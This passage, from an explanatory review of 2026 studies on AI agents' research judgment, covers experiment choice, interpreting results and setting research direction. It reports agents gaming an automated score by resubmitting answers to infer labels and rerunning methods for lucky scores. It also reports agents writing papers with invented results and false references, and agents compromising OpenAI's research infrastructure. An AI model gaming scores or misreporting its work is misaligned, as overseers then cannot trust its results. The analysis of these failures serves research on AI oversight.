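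Most proposals stayed close to the paper. About two-thirds extended it, a quarter checked one of its claims and only 5% opened a new direction. Kanke also had each model list ten obvious follow-ups after reading only the paper, and 44% of the proposed experiments matched something on these lists. For a paper on a faster way to generate text, all four larger models wrote down the same experiment first, both alone and as teams.

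The models were less successful at choosing among their own proposals. Their top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the model had written first did about as well. The ranking's advantage was 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −8 to 15, which is not good evidence of a useful advantage but doesn't rule one out. Models tended to rank experiments in the order they had written them, and to write the obvious ones first. The first experiment they wrote was on a list of obvious follow-ups in 61% of cases, and the fifth in 35%.

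Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), so lower is better. The models scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 they would have scored by always forecasting the usual pass rate. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five plans did about as well, so the original's work on the code and the literature had not measurably improved its forecasts. This may be because the plans had to be detailed enough for another agent to carry out, and so already contained most of what the original knew.

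A model can pass more of its own tests without having better taste in experiments. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol met their own thresholds in only 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. But the GPT models had set stricter tests, and they also proposed two-thirds of the experiments that were both non-obvious and went beyond the paper. Rewarding agents for passing their own tests would encourage them to set easy tests and ask predictable questions.

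Kanke did not compare the models with human researchers, who might also write down their best idea first or be no better at ranking their own proposals. AI models supplied all the verdicts, and the auditors too tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher, so they may have marked down a model with more unusual taste. The models also knew that their ranking had no consequences, because every experiment would run. Kanke suggests giving both agents and people a fixed budget to divide among their own proposals, which would give the ranking consequences.

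### Predicting what researchers did next

Another way to assess a proposed experiment is to compare it with what real researchers did at the same point. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the histories of 599 AI research projects from their code repositories, which record every saved change in order. Fewer than one in twenty of the papers they considered had a history detailed enough to use. A language model grouped the saved changes into 13,271 research decisions, such as adding a dataset or replacing part of a method.

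They then gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the first one, two or three decisions of a project and asked it to predict the next. A judge model compared the prediction with the actual decision, awarding up to two points for changing the same part of the project and up to two for making the same kind of change. In some versions, Gemini also received general lessons that another model had drawn from 19 other projects. The scores below are averaged over the versions with one, two and three earlier decisions.

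| Help given | Score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Lessons from finished papers | 1.33 |
| Lessons from project histories in scrambled order | 1.35 |
| Lessons from project histories in the right order | 1.62 |

Lessons from the order in which people had made their decisions helped on average, but lessons from finished papers didn't. This supports the earlier argument that models can learn judgment better from AI companies' internal records than from published papers. Reinforcement learning on the histories also raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 1.20 to 1.51.

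Matching researchers' choices is an imperfect measure of good judgment, however. A model that proposes a better experiment than the researchers did may score nothing. A model can also earn full marks for predicting a decision the researchers later regretted, and they abandoned or replaced about 24% of the decisions in the collection. The test better measures whether a model understands how projects usually unfold than whether it could improve on them.

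### Nine agents and one open problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, went further and left nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a weak model with half a billion parameters takes the place of the people. It labels training examples, getting some of them wrong, and a stronger model with 4 billion parameters has to learn from the labels without picking up the mistakes. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered,

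PGR = (p − w) / (c − w)

where p is the strong model's performance after training with the new method, w is the weak model's performance, and c is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

On a task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, and they reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

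The comparison was uneven. The two people were tuning published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the people worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Most importantly, people had chosen a problem with a single clear score and built the system that calculated it.

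People also gave the agents a little direction. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had, a PGR a little below 0.69. A few words of guidance may therefore have accounted for more than a quarter of the gap.

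More detailed guidance made the results worse. Agents did badly when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing. They also did badly when Claude drew up a long list of specific ideas in advance, because many sensible-sounding ideas didn't work. When left to decide for themselves, agents first ran quick tests of an idea's basic assumption, and ran full training only if the assumption was true. They also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. This fits the TasteVal finding that models can choose experiments well by responding to results, even if they cannot reliably predict those results.

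The agents' best method also worked on other kinds of data, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still twice the human baseline. Their second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but lowered performance in coding. The researchers tried only one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and it improved the score by half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect that they applied it badly, but they also found that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

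Some agents exploited the score. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit everything and work out the correct label from whether the score went up. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but none of them had foreseen these tricks.

### Can many cheap trials replace good choices?

Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. Agents that can run many experiments cheaply may find by chance what a researcher with excellent taste would have chosen, or succeed with an idea that the researcher would have dropped.

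More evidence comes from a later project by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery. Each attempt trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers also contributed 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours of searching.

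Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' winner was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and the test had some random error, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. In 26 of the 39 attempts that Chen and colleagues classified as cheating, the agents reran the same method, apparently to get a higher score by chance.

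Luck doesn't explain the whole result, since the winning methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Testing broadly seems to have mattered. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and when Chen and colleagues let them optimise for only one, the result did not generalise. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, varying only the training data. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. This is more encouraging for frontier development than the earlier failure on Claude Sonnet 4, although here the agent worked directly on the production model instead of transferring a method from a small one.

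Human guidance didn't help this time. Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from a researcher's idea and left 30 others to choose their own, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents different human ideas made no difference either. The newer agents began with a shared survey of the literature, which may have replaced the vague starting points used in the earlier project. The faults were also well studied. For flattery, 98% of the agents' methods took the same basic approach, following published work. Agents lose little by all trying the same approach when the literature already contains one that works, but on a less familiar problem this habit could leave the best ideas untested.

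Running many trials also means choosing between testing something new and repeating a promising test. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) found that language models often make this choice badly when results are noisy. Three of the five models tested used so much of their budget on repeats that they ran short of new candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and often went ahead with a candidate it had measured only once. Letting models reason for longer about each experiment didn't solve the problem. *Explore or Confirm?* recommends a simple rule of remeasuring the current leader in every round and the top few candidates at the end.

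How far volume can replace taste depends mostly on the cost of a trial. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, and one in fifty of an agent's. The chance that at least one of n ideas works is

1 − (1 − q)^n

where q is the success rate. The researcher has a 67% chance of at least one success in 5 trials. The agent needs 55 trials for the same chance. At $2 per processor-hour, the costs compare as follows.

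| One trial | Cost of one | 5 trials | 55 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes on one processor | $1 | $5 | $55 |
| A standard SmolLM3 ablation | About $580 | $2,900 | $32,000 |
| A run the size of Olmo 3's | $2.75 million | $14 million | $151 million |

In the first case, taste hardly matters, because all 55 trials together cost less than half an hour of a researcher's time at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. In the last case, poor taste would cost $137 million. The calculation also assumes that the agent's ideas are independent. If the agent keeps trying variations on one theme, 55 attempts may be worth no more than a handful, and if the theme is wrong, extra attempts won't help.

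Agents can now do much of a lab's early search on small models by trial and error, at least when there is a reliable score. But a large search produces many methods that look promising, and the lab can test only a few of them on a large model, where a wrong choice again wastes a lot of compute. In the weak-to-strong project, people chose a single method to try on Claude Sonnet 4, and it didn't work.

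## Interpreting results and knowing when the evidence is sufficient

When an experiment finishes, someone has to decide what the result means. The team that doubled the mathematics in its training data has to rule out chance, bugs and other explanations for its one-point gain. Then it has to decide whether to test further, drop the idea or report a finding.

### How a gain of one point can vanish

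Two training runs with the same recipe rarely get the same score, because each begins from different random parameters. Suppose the old mix scored 30.0 on mathematics and the new mix 31.0. The team then trains four more models on each mix, changing only the random starting point.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix | 30.0 | 31.4 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
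| New mix | 31.0 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 30.6 | 30.8 | 30.9 |

The gain has shrunk from 1.0 points to 0.1. Scores from repeated runs of the same mix have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.7, or about 1 point. Single runs of two equally good mixes would differ by a point or more about three times in ten, so the first comparison is very weak evidence.

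The ten runs don't prove that the extra mathematics is useless, either. The 95% confidence interval for the gain goes from −0.9 to 1.1 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of d points, the team needs about

n = 16s² / d²

runs of each mix, where s is the standard deviation between runs. For a gain of one point, that means 8 runs of each mix, or about $9,300 at the $580 that a standard SmolLM3 ablation costs. For half a point, it means 32 of each and $37,000. The formula can't tell the team whether half a point is worth that much.

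Repeating the runs only helps rule out chance. A bug in sampling the web pages would affect all five runs of the new mix, and their average could show a steady gain that has nothing to do with mathematics. To find the bug, someone would have to suspect it and look at the data.

### Two research questions, six days each

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can handle such decisions without a score to guide them. Their project, CRUX, took the main research questions from two conference submissions that were not yet public. One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it learned from.

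In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe a shadow evaluation, in which an agent shadows an original study. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, a separate budget for processors, and full web access. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

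The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing their own computing environments. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. Most of the problems came from how the agents handled the results.

The agent studying personas planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours because a quick test looked positive. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and gave up on all six within 14 hours, after small tests on artificially altered data. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

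For example, suppose each of six approaches has a 30% chance of working, and a small test detects a working approach only half the time but never passes a useless one. An approach that fails the test still has a 0.15 / 0.85 = 18% chance of working. If all six fail and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is still 69%.

A second AI agent, which saw only the paper, repeatedly reviewed the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, such as hand-picked examples, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents gave all the complaints similar weight and mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A more lenient AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that in their final reports.

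Both also stopped too early. They left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, it instead used up the $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out hypotheses and leaving little for testing its best candidate properly.

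Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail in these ways, and newer models may do better. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already spent several months answering the same questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper, so they could not reply that they had reached no conclusion in six days. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias.

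On TasteVal, by contrast, Opus 4.8 was not far behind the best human experts. The tasks were different, but TasteVal also gave the model a reliable score after each experiment, so it didn't need to make many of the judgments that the CRUX agents had to make for themselves.

### Papers that contradict their own code

The CRUX papers drew poor conclusions, but their results were real. Other agents have reported results they never obtained. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three programming agents write 117 computer science papers based on ideas the agents came up with, then compared each paper with its code and logs.

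| Agent | Paper contradicts code or results | False references | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Kimi Code invented results and reported comparisons it had never run. Codex was far more accurate but attempted less. It planned about 6 experiments per paper, compared with 11 for Claude Code and 13 for Kimi Code, and often called its work a pilot study. Some papers with too little evidence relied on a single random starting point, the same mistake as in the data mix example. Codex's average review score fell slightly when it had faster hardware (eight H100s).

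Someone who reads only the paper can easily miss these problems. An AI reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave typical human submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference. AI reviewers that could also inspect the code and logs scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower.

The models in that study date from early 2026, but newer agents have the same problem. In October, *Into the Unknown* (Welleck et al., 2026) tested nine frontier agents on unpublished research directions from scientists at US national laboratories. Of the 135 papers the agents wrote, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that agents' best attempts to invent a training technique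 achieved 15% of the gains from a recent technique developed by humans. Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI will claim it can already automate AI R&D.

### A bias toward approval

Some experiments can't support their intended conclusion whatever the result, for instance because they compare a new method only with weak alternatives. A good researcher notices this before running the experiment. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do too, using 1,099 research plans extracted from ICLR submissions, with the results removed. Human reviewers had judged 458 of the original papers unsound and 641 sound.

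On average, twelve models approved 74% of the unsound plans and 92% of the sound ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong, approval fell to 20% for unsound plans and 36% for sound ones.

| Instructions | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 58 | 42 |
| Standard | 53 | 31 |
| Strict | 21 | 8 |

With the standard instructions, 37% of the approved plans would be unsound, hardly better than the 42% a laboratory would get without any filter. The strict instructions mostly made the models more negative about sound and unsound plans alike. If both kinds of plan count equally, the models were right 59% of the time with the standard instructions and 58% with the strict ones, and guessing would score 50%. Results differed widely between models. With the strict instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from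 63% to 69%, while GPT-5.4 rejected every plan and fell from 70% to 50%.

The original reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their verdicts. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. The models still approved 65% of the plans these researchers judged unsound. Only one of the researchers judged each plan, so we don't know how well a second would have done by the same standard.

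### Confidence in one's own work

An agent that works alone also has to judge whether it has succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgment by giving models 100 difficult programming tasks. Another copy of the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct, without being able to run the tests.

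| Model | Average estimate | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also did a poor job of distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. Given one of each, GPT-5.2-Codex would rate the correct one higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did slightly better, at 62%, when it saw only the task and the existing code. The difference could be chance, but all three models showed the same pattern. Seeing a plausible solution may lead a model to give too little weight to how hard the task is.

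Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured what overconfidence costs. They offered models a series of nine programming jobs, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. If the chance of success is p, the expected profit in dollars is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so a job is worth taking only if p is above one half. An agent that puts its chances at 73% when they are really 35% expects to make 46 cents and instead loses 30 cents on average.

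The models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, so most of the losses came from inaccurate estimates. Some models learned from failure. Claude Sonnet models started turning down more jobs and earned more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. But in a separate test on longer tasks, the Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

These models are now old, and overconfidence is no longer universal. In October 2026, Kanke found that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 underestimated how often their experiments would pass their own tests, though GPT-6 Astra and three other models still overestimated it.

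### What models are good at checking

Models do much better when they have to find a specific error. Claude, for example, diagnosed the crashing training jobs in a fraction of the usual time. Similarly, in the OpenAI figures that Udinmwen reports, agents succeeded far more often at checks on training runs than at research tasks.

Even the CRUX agents were careful about this. When a second experiment seemed to overturn the negative finding about tables, which would have made the paper more exciting, the agent rechecked the statistics and found a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which subordinate agents had invented or misdescribed results, and the lead agent had caught all five.

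Tests with planted errors support the same conclusion. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound plans so that the experiment no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Kanke had a model insert one defect into copies of ten finished experiments. A panel of three AI auditors caught eight of the defects and raised no false alarms about the originals.

In each case, the error contradicts something the model can look up, such as a log or the stated hypothesis. An agent deciding whether six failed tests justify giving up has nothing similar to check. The AI reviewers' repeated rejections of the CRUX drafts are only weak evidence that models can make this broader kind of judgment too. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

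### Ability and incentive

A model may misjudge its evidence because it can't tell that the evidence is weak. Or training may have taught it to make weak evidence look strong, which can happen when the grader sees only the final report. Suppose an honest report of a failed experiment earns a reward of h and an invented success earns s, unless a check exposes it and the reward drops to zero. If the check works with probability c, inventing a success pays whenever

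(1 − c)s > h

With h = 4 and s = 6, the checks must expose more than a third of the inventions to make honesty the better strategy.

The CRUX failures look mostly like a lack of ability. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and records and found no significant attempts to game the review. The agents had dropped attractive claims and reported negative findings instead. Some of the project's collaborators disagreed, arguing that settling early for a negative result resembles gaming.

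Invented results look more like a problem of incentives, especially with Claude Code, which tended to produce them after experiments had failed. Some contradictions could still be honest mistakes by an agent that had lost track of its settings, much as the CRUX agents forgot their page limits. Approval bias is also hard to classify. Ho and colleagues found that one Qwen model showed about the same bias before and after it was trained to follow instructions, so training that rewards agreeable answers may not be the cause.

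If the problem is ability, asking a better question can help. Kaddour and colleagues told the checking model to look for bugs instead of asking whether the solution was correct. In one case, the model found that a later step would discard the new information added by a faulty one-line fix, which lowered its confidence in the fix from 85% to 25%. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on incorrect solutions than on correct ones, although the difference could be chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell equally on both, and a simple statistical correction based on past results worked far better.

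Fixed rules, such as choosing the number of repeat runs in advance, could also make up for poor judgment, provided the agent can't waive them. Kirgis and colleagues required 48 hours of exploration before writing but let a second agent lift the requirement, and both main agents still committed too early. Asking a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, for better rules didn't solve the problem. After studying the pilot runs, it made sweeping changes to the agents' instructions and gave far too much weight to a single example.

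Incentive problems call for graders who can check the work itself. When Kanke deleted the agents' submitted results and reran their code on a new machine, 403 of 407 experiments passed or failed as before. A laboratory that did this during training would give agents little reason to invent numbers, and it could also reward them for reporting that the evidence is inconclusive. Neither measure would have fixed the problem with the CRUX papers, because their agents reported results honestly but ran the wrong experiments.

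Zhang and colleagues found that AI reviewers give credit for honesty about negative results where human reviewers would not. A model trained on AI reviewers' grades might therefore learn to write honest reports of experiments that were too small to show anything.

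## Choosing problems and setting research direction

Even the most independent agents described so far started from a question or paper that people gave them. Setting a research direction means choosing the question and deciding what would count as success. Suppose the team whose model was weak at mathematics could instead spend the next six months improving the model's handling of long documents or making it cheaper to run. Benchmarks can measure progress towards each of these goals, but not whether five more points in mathematics are worth more than halving the running cost.

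A team that regrets its choice of direction may also have spent months collecting data and writing code that it no longer needs, whereas a regretted ablation wastes only a day or two.

This makes the skill hard to measure in anyone, human or AI. Suppose each six-month project either succeeds or fails, and projects chosen at random succeed half the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that someone whose choices succeed 60% of the time is better than random, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an observer needs about

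n = (1.64 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / 0.1² ≈ 152

projects. One team starting two projects a year would take 76 years to complete them. Twenty teams would take nearly four years, and by then the AI model under test would be obsolete. Researchers therefore rely on quicker substitutes, such as experts' opinions of a model's proposals, or a comparison with what people went on to do.

### Designing a useful test

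METR's update of 20 November 2026 included both coding tasks and tasks that depend on judgment. In one of the judgment tasks, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

Designing an evaluation is a good small-scale example of setting a research direction. The designer has to pick an ability that matters, find tasks that reveal it and decide how to score them, and no program can check whether the result was worth building. We can't judge how bad the models' failure is without knowing how often METR's staff find a colleague's first proposal useful, because an organisation with high standards may reject most of those too.

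The models are improving at this task. METR describes designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The staff found none of the designs useful, so a design can clear the bar without being useful. METR also can't calculate a rate of progress from two verbal grades, as it can for time horizons. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. Kinniment and colleagues describe AI capabilities in their title as "getting harder to measure".

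In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is somewhat relevant to research direction, because the case for a direction is often an argument that no available experiment can settle. The comparison is limited because research eventually produces results, while philosophers can disagree for centuries. If the models were graded against people's scores, a model could also lose points for an unusual but defensible score.

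METR (2026) had seen a related weakness in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release. The model did well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The poor choices came from one task in a quick evaluation, but they fit the TasteVal result that models did much worse once they had to find their own measure of progress.

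### Comparing proposals with what people did next

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) tested on a much larger scale whether models choose the same research as people. AI agents searched a collection of literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models (which predict how an environment will change). The agents then wrote research proposals, which the study compared with 11,566 papers that researchers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

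Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The main comparison used 28,800 of them, with 300 from each model in each area under each of four conditions. In the freest condition, an agent was told only its area. In the other three, it received either a topic, an overview of the area's most common tasks and methods, or a topic and access to other agents' earlier proposals.

To compare ideas, a language model summarised every paper and proposal in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For each human paper, a search program found the five most similar proposals. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged, part by part, whether any of the five agreed with the paper. Rare kinds of agreement count for more, with a weight of

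w = −log₂ p

where p is the share of human papers that agree with a similar human paper on that part. In automated research, 38% of papers share their motivation with another paper, which gives a weight of 1.4. Only 3% share a research plan, which gives a weight of 5.1. Each paper's score is the weight of its matched parts divided by the total weight. If the proposals include a paper's problem and motivation but not its approach or plan, the paper scores a little over a quarter of the maximum.

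People don't agree with one another much either. Zhong and colleagues compared the human papers with each other and found an average score between 11% and 14%, depending on the area. The models scored roughly 2%, about 18% of the human level. They did slightly better at choosing what to read, with a citation match score that was 26% of the human level.

The next table shows how many human papers in automated research had a match on each part. The two models had received topics.

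| Part of the idea | Matched by other human papers | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Motivation | 38.3% | 14.1% | 4.8% |
| Approach | 4.5% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble knowing how to pursue a problem than knowing which problem to work on. The raw percentages exaggerate this difference, because an approach is more specific than a problem and people also agree on approaches less often. Relative to the human level, DeepSeek's model still gets worse as the ideas become more specific, falling from 18% on problems to 3% on plans. Llama's pattern is less clear, with 28% on problems, 35% on approaches and 18% on plans. Both models are also far below the human level on problems, so they still have trouble choosing what to work on.

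The best support for the conclusion comes from a broader comparison. Zhong and colleagues took the 1,136 human papers in automated research and equally large sets of proposals from DeepSeek's model, and labelled each document with the task it addressed and the method it used.

| Source | Different tasks | Different methods | Different combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |
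| Agents choosing freely | 36 | 103 | 710 |
| Agents with the overview | 39 | 114 | 847 |
| Agents with a topic | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
| Agents with a topic and earlier proposals | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |

The last group of agents covered nearly all the tasks and methods that people commonly used, but only about half of the combinations, weighted by how common they were, and it rarely arrived at the same concrete ideas as people did. Zhong and colleagues had assigned these agents their topics, mostly according to how common each topic was in the existing literature, so the agents hadn't found the community's topics for themselves.

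When the agents chose for themselves, more than a thousand proposals addressed only 36 tasks. This result bears most directly on setting direction, and it is much less favourable to the models. Copies of one model with the same instructions tend to make similar choices, as the Claude agents in the weak-to-strong project did when they had no starting points. A thousand human researchers have different training, colleagues and equipment. Showing the agents which topics were already crowded barely helped. A laboratory could easily spread its agents out by assigning topics, but whoever drew up the list would then be setting much of the direction.

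Having models write more proposals didn't close the gap with people. Zhong and colleagues increased the number for two models from 300 to the number of human papers in each area, up to 17 times as many. Agreement rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level, so the gap can't be explained by 300 proposals being too few to cover an area with 5,188 papers.

### Whether agreement shows good taste

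One of the study's examples shows why a model that fails to match people may not have poor taste. Some language models consist partly of many small networks called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Fetching an expert from slower memory causes delays. A human team retrained the part of the model that selects experts to favour recently used ones. Qwen3.8-27B proposed predicting which experts the model would need and fetching them early. Its proposal counts as a mismatch on approach, although it could work just as well.

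The research community's choices are also a doubtful standard for judging a model's choice of problems. If Hamming was right that most scientists work on problems they don't consider important, a model could match their choices closely and still choose badly. A proposal years ahead of the field would also get no credit.

Expert reviews provide a check on the measure. Eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 of the AI proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. The table shows their overall ratings alongside each model's agreement with the human papers, averaged over the four areas for agents that had a topic and could see earlier proposals.

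| Source | Agreement with human papers | Reviewers' rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 |
| Human papers | 12.3% | 49.5 |

Models with more agreement almost always received lower ratings. The reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model, so the order in the middle may be due to chance, but the difference between Llama and DeepSeek is large. Agreement is therefore a bad way to rank these models' taste. Vagueness may explain the pattern, since a proposal to "improve efficiency through better scheduling" overlaps with many papers but is a poor plan for any of them.

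Whether newer models look better than older ones depends on the measure. The two models trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human level of agreement, while the four newer ones reached 14%, even though the newer ones may have seen some of the 2026 papers in training. But reviewers rated the newer models higher, at 42 on average compared with 31 for the older ones.

To defend the comparison with people, Zhong and colleagues infer from reviewers' ratings that the proposals matching no human paper are mostly weaker, rather than good ideas that the community had overlooked. Reviewers rated the expected success of these proposals at 47 out of 100, compared with 54 for proposals that did match a paper and 71 for the human papers.

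The evidence for that is weak. Each group contained only 48 proposals, and their overall ratings were almost the same, at 38 and 39. Reviewers also guessed that the author was an AI in 86% of their reviews of AI proposals, so the reviews weren't fully blind. The human papers had an advantage on expected success, since people tend to publish the projects that worked. Reviewers rated DeepSeek's proposals above the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, but below them for feasibility and expected success.

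Reviewers can misjudge whether an idea will succeed. In the experiment where 43 researchers carried out ideas, reviewers had been too optimistic about the AI ideas, so the true gap here could be larger than the ratings suggest. Carrying out a random sample of the unmatched proposals would be a much better test than asking for more opinions.

None of the six models was a leading laboratory's best, and each agent had only 20 steps to plan, search and write. *IdeaTaste* is therefore decent evidence that cheaper models without guidance concentrate on a few topics, but weak evidence about how well the strongest models would choose given several days to read and run pilot experiments.

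### Who decides inside the laboratories

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday in its research organisation. It sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research activities, which begins with deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total.

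This share is a poor measure of who sets the direction, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. An agent could choose a team's work for the next quarter in a single page and hardly affect it. OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities is better evidence, as is the amount of help agents needed with smaller decisions. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

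The figures OpenAI published on 18 November don't change this, because they measure how agents performed on tasks that employees had assigned. Even a 100% success rate wouldn't show whether the agents could have chosen those tasks themselves. Udinmwen quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". OpenAI did report in September that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often, so the division of work between researchers and agents is shifting, but it gave no example of an agent choosing a research programme.

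Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports that the model's gains were above the previous trend. One possible explanation was that AI had begun to speed up the research itself. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this, which the company described as compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that the gains came from other factors and that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. By August, no category of work in the company's automation index was fully autonomous.

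Even a clear case of AI speeding up research wouldn't show that AI had chosen the direction. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model forgets early training data and asks Claude to investigate. Claude devises and tests 20 remedies, and one of them greatly improves the next model. A month later, the staff may remember the whole thing as Claude's discovery, even though the researcher identified the problem. To assign credit properly, someone would have to check the records to see who first suggested the problem, the approach and the measure of success.

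Companies may also reserve some decisions about direction for people, even when a model could make them well. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used in training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. In the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

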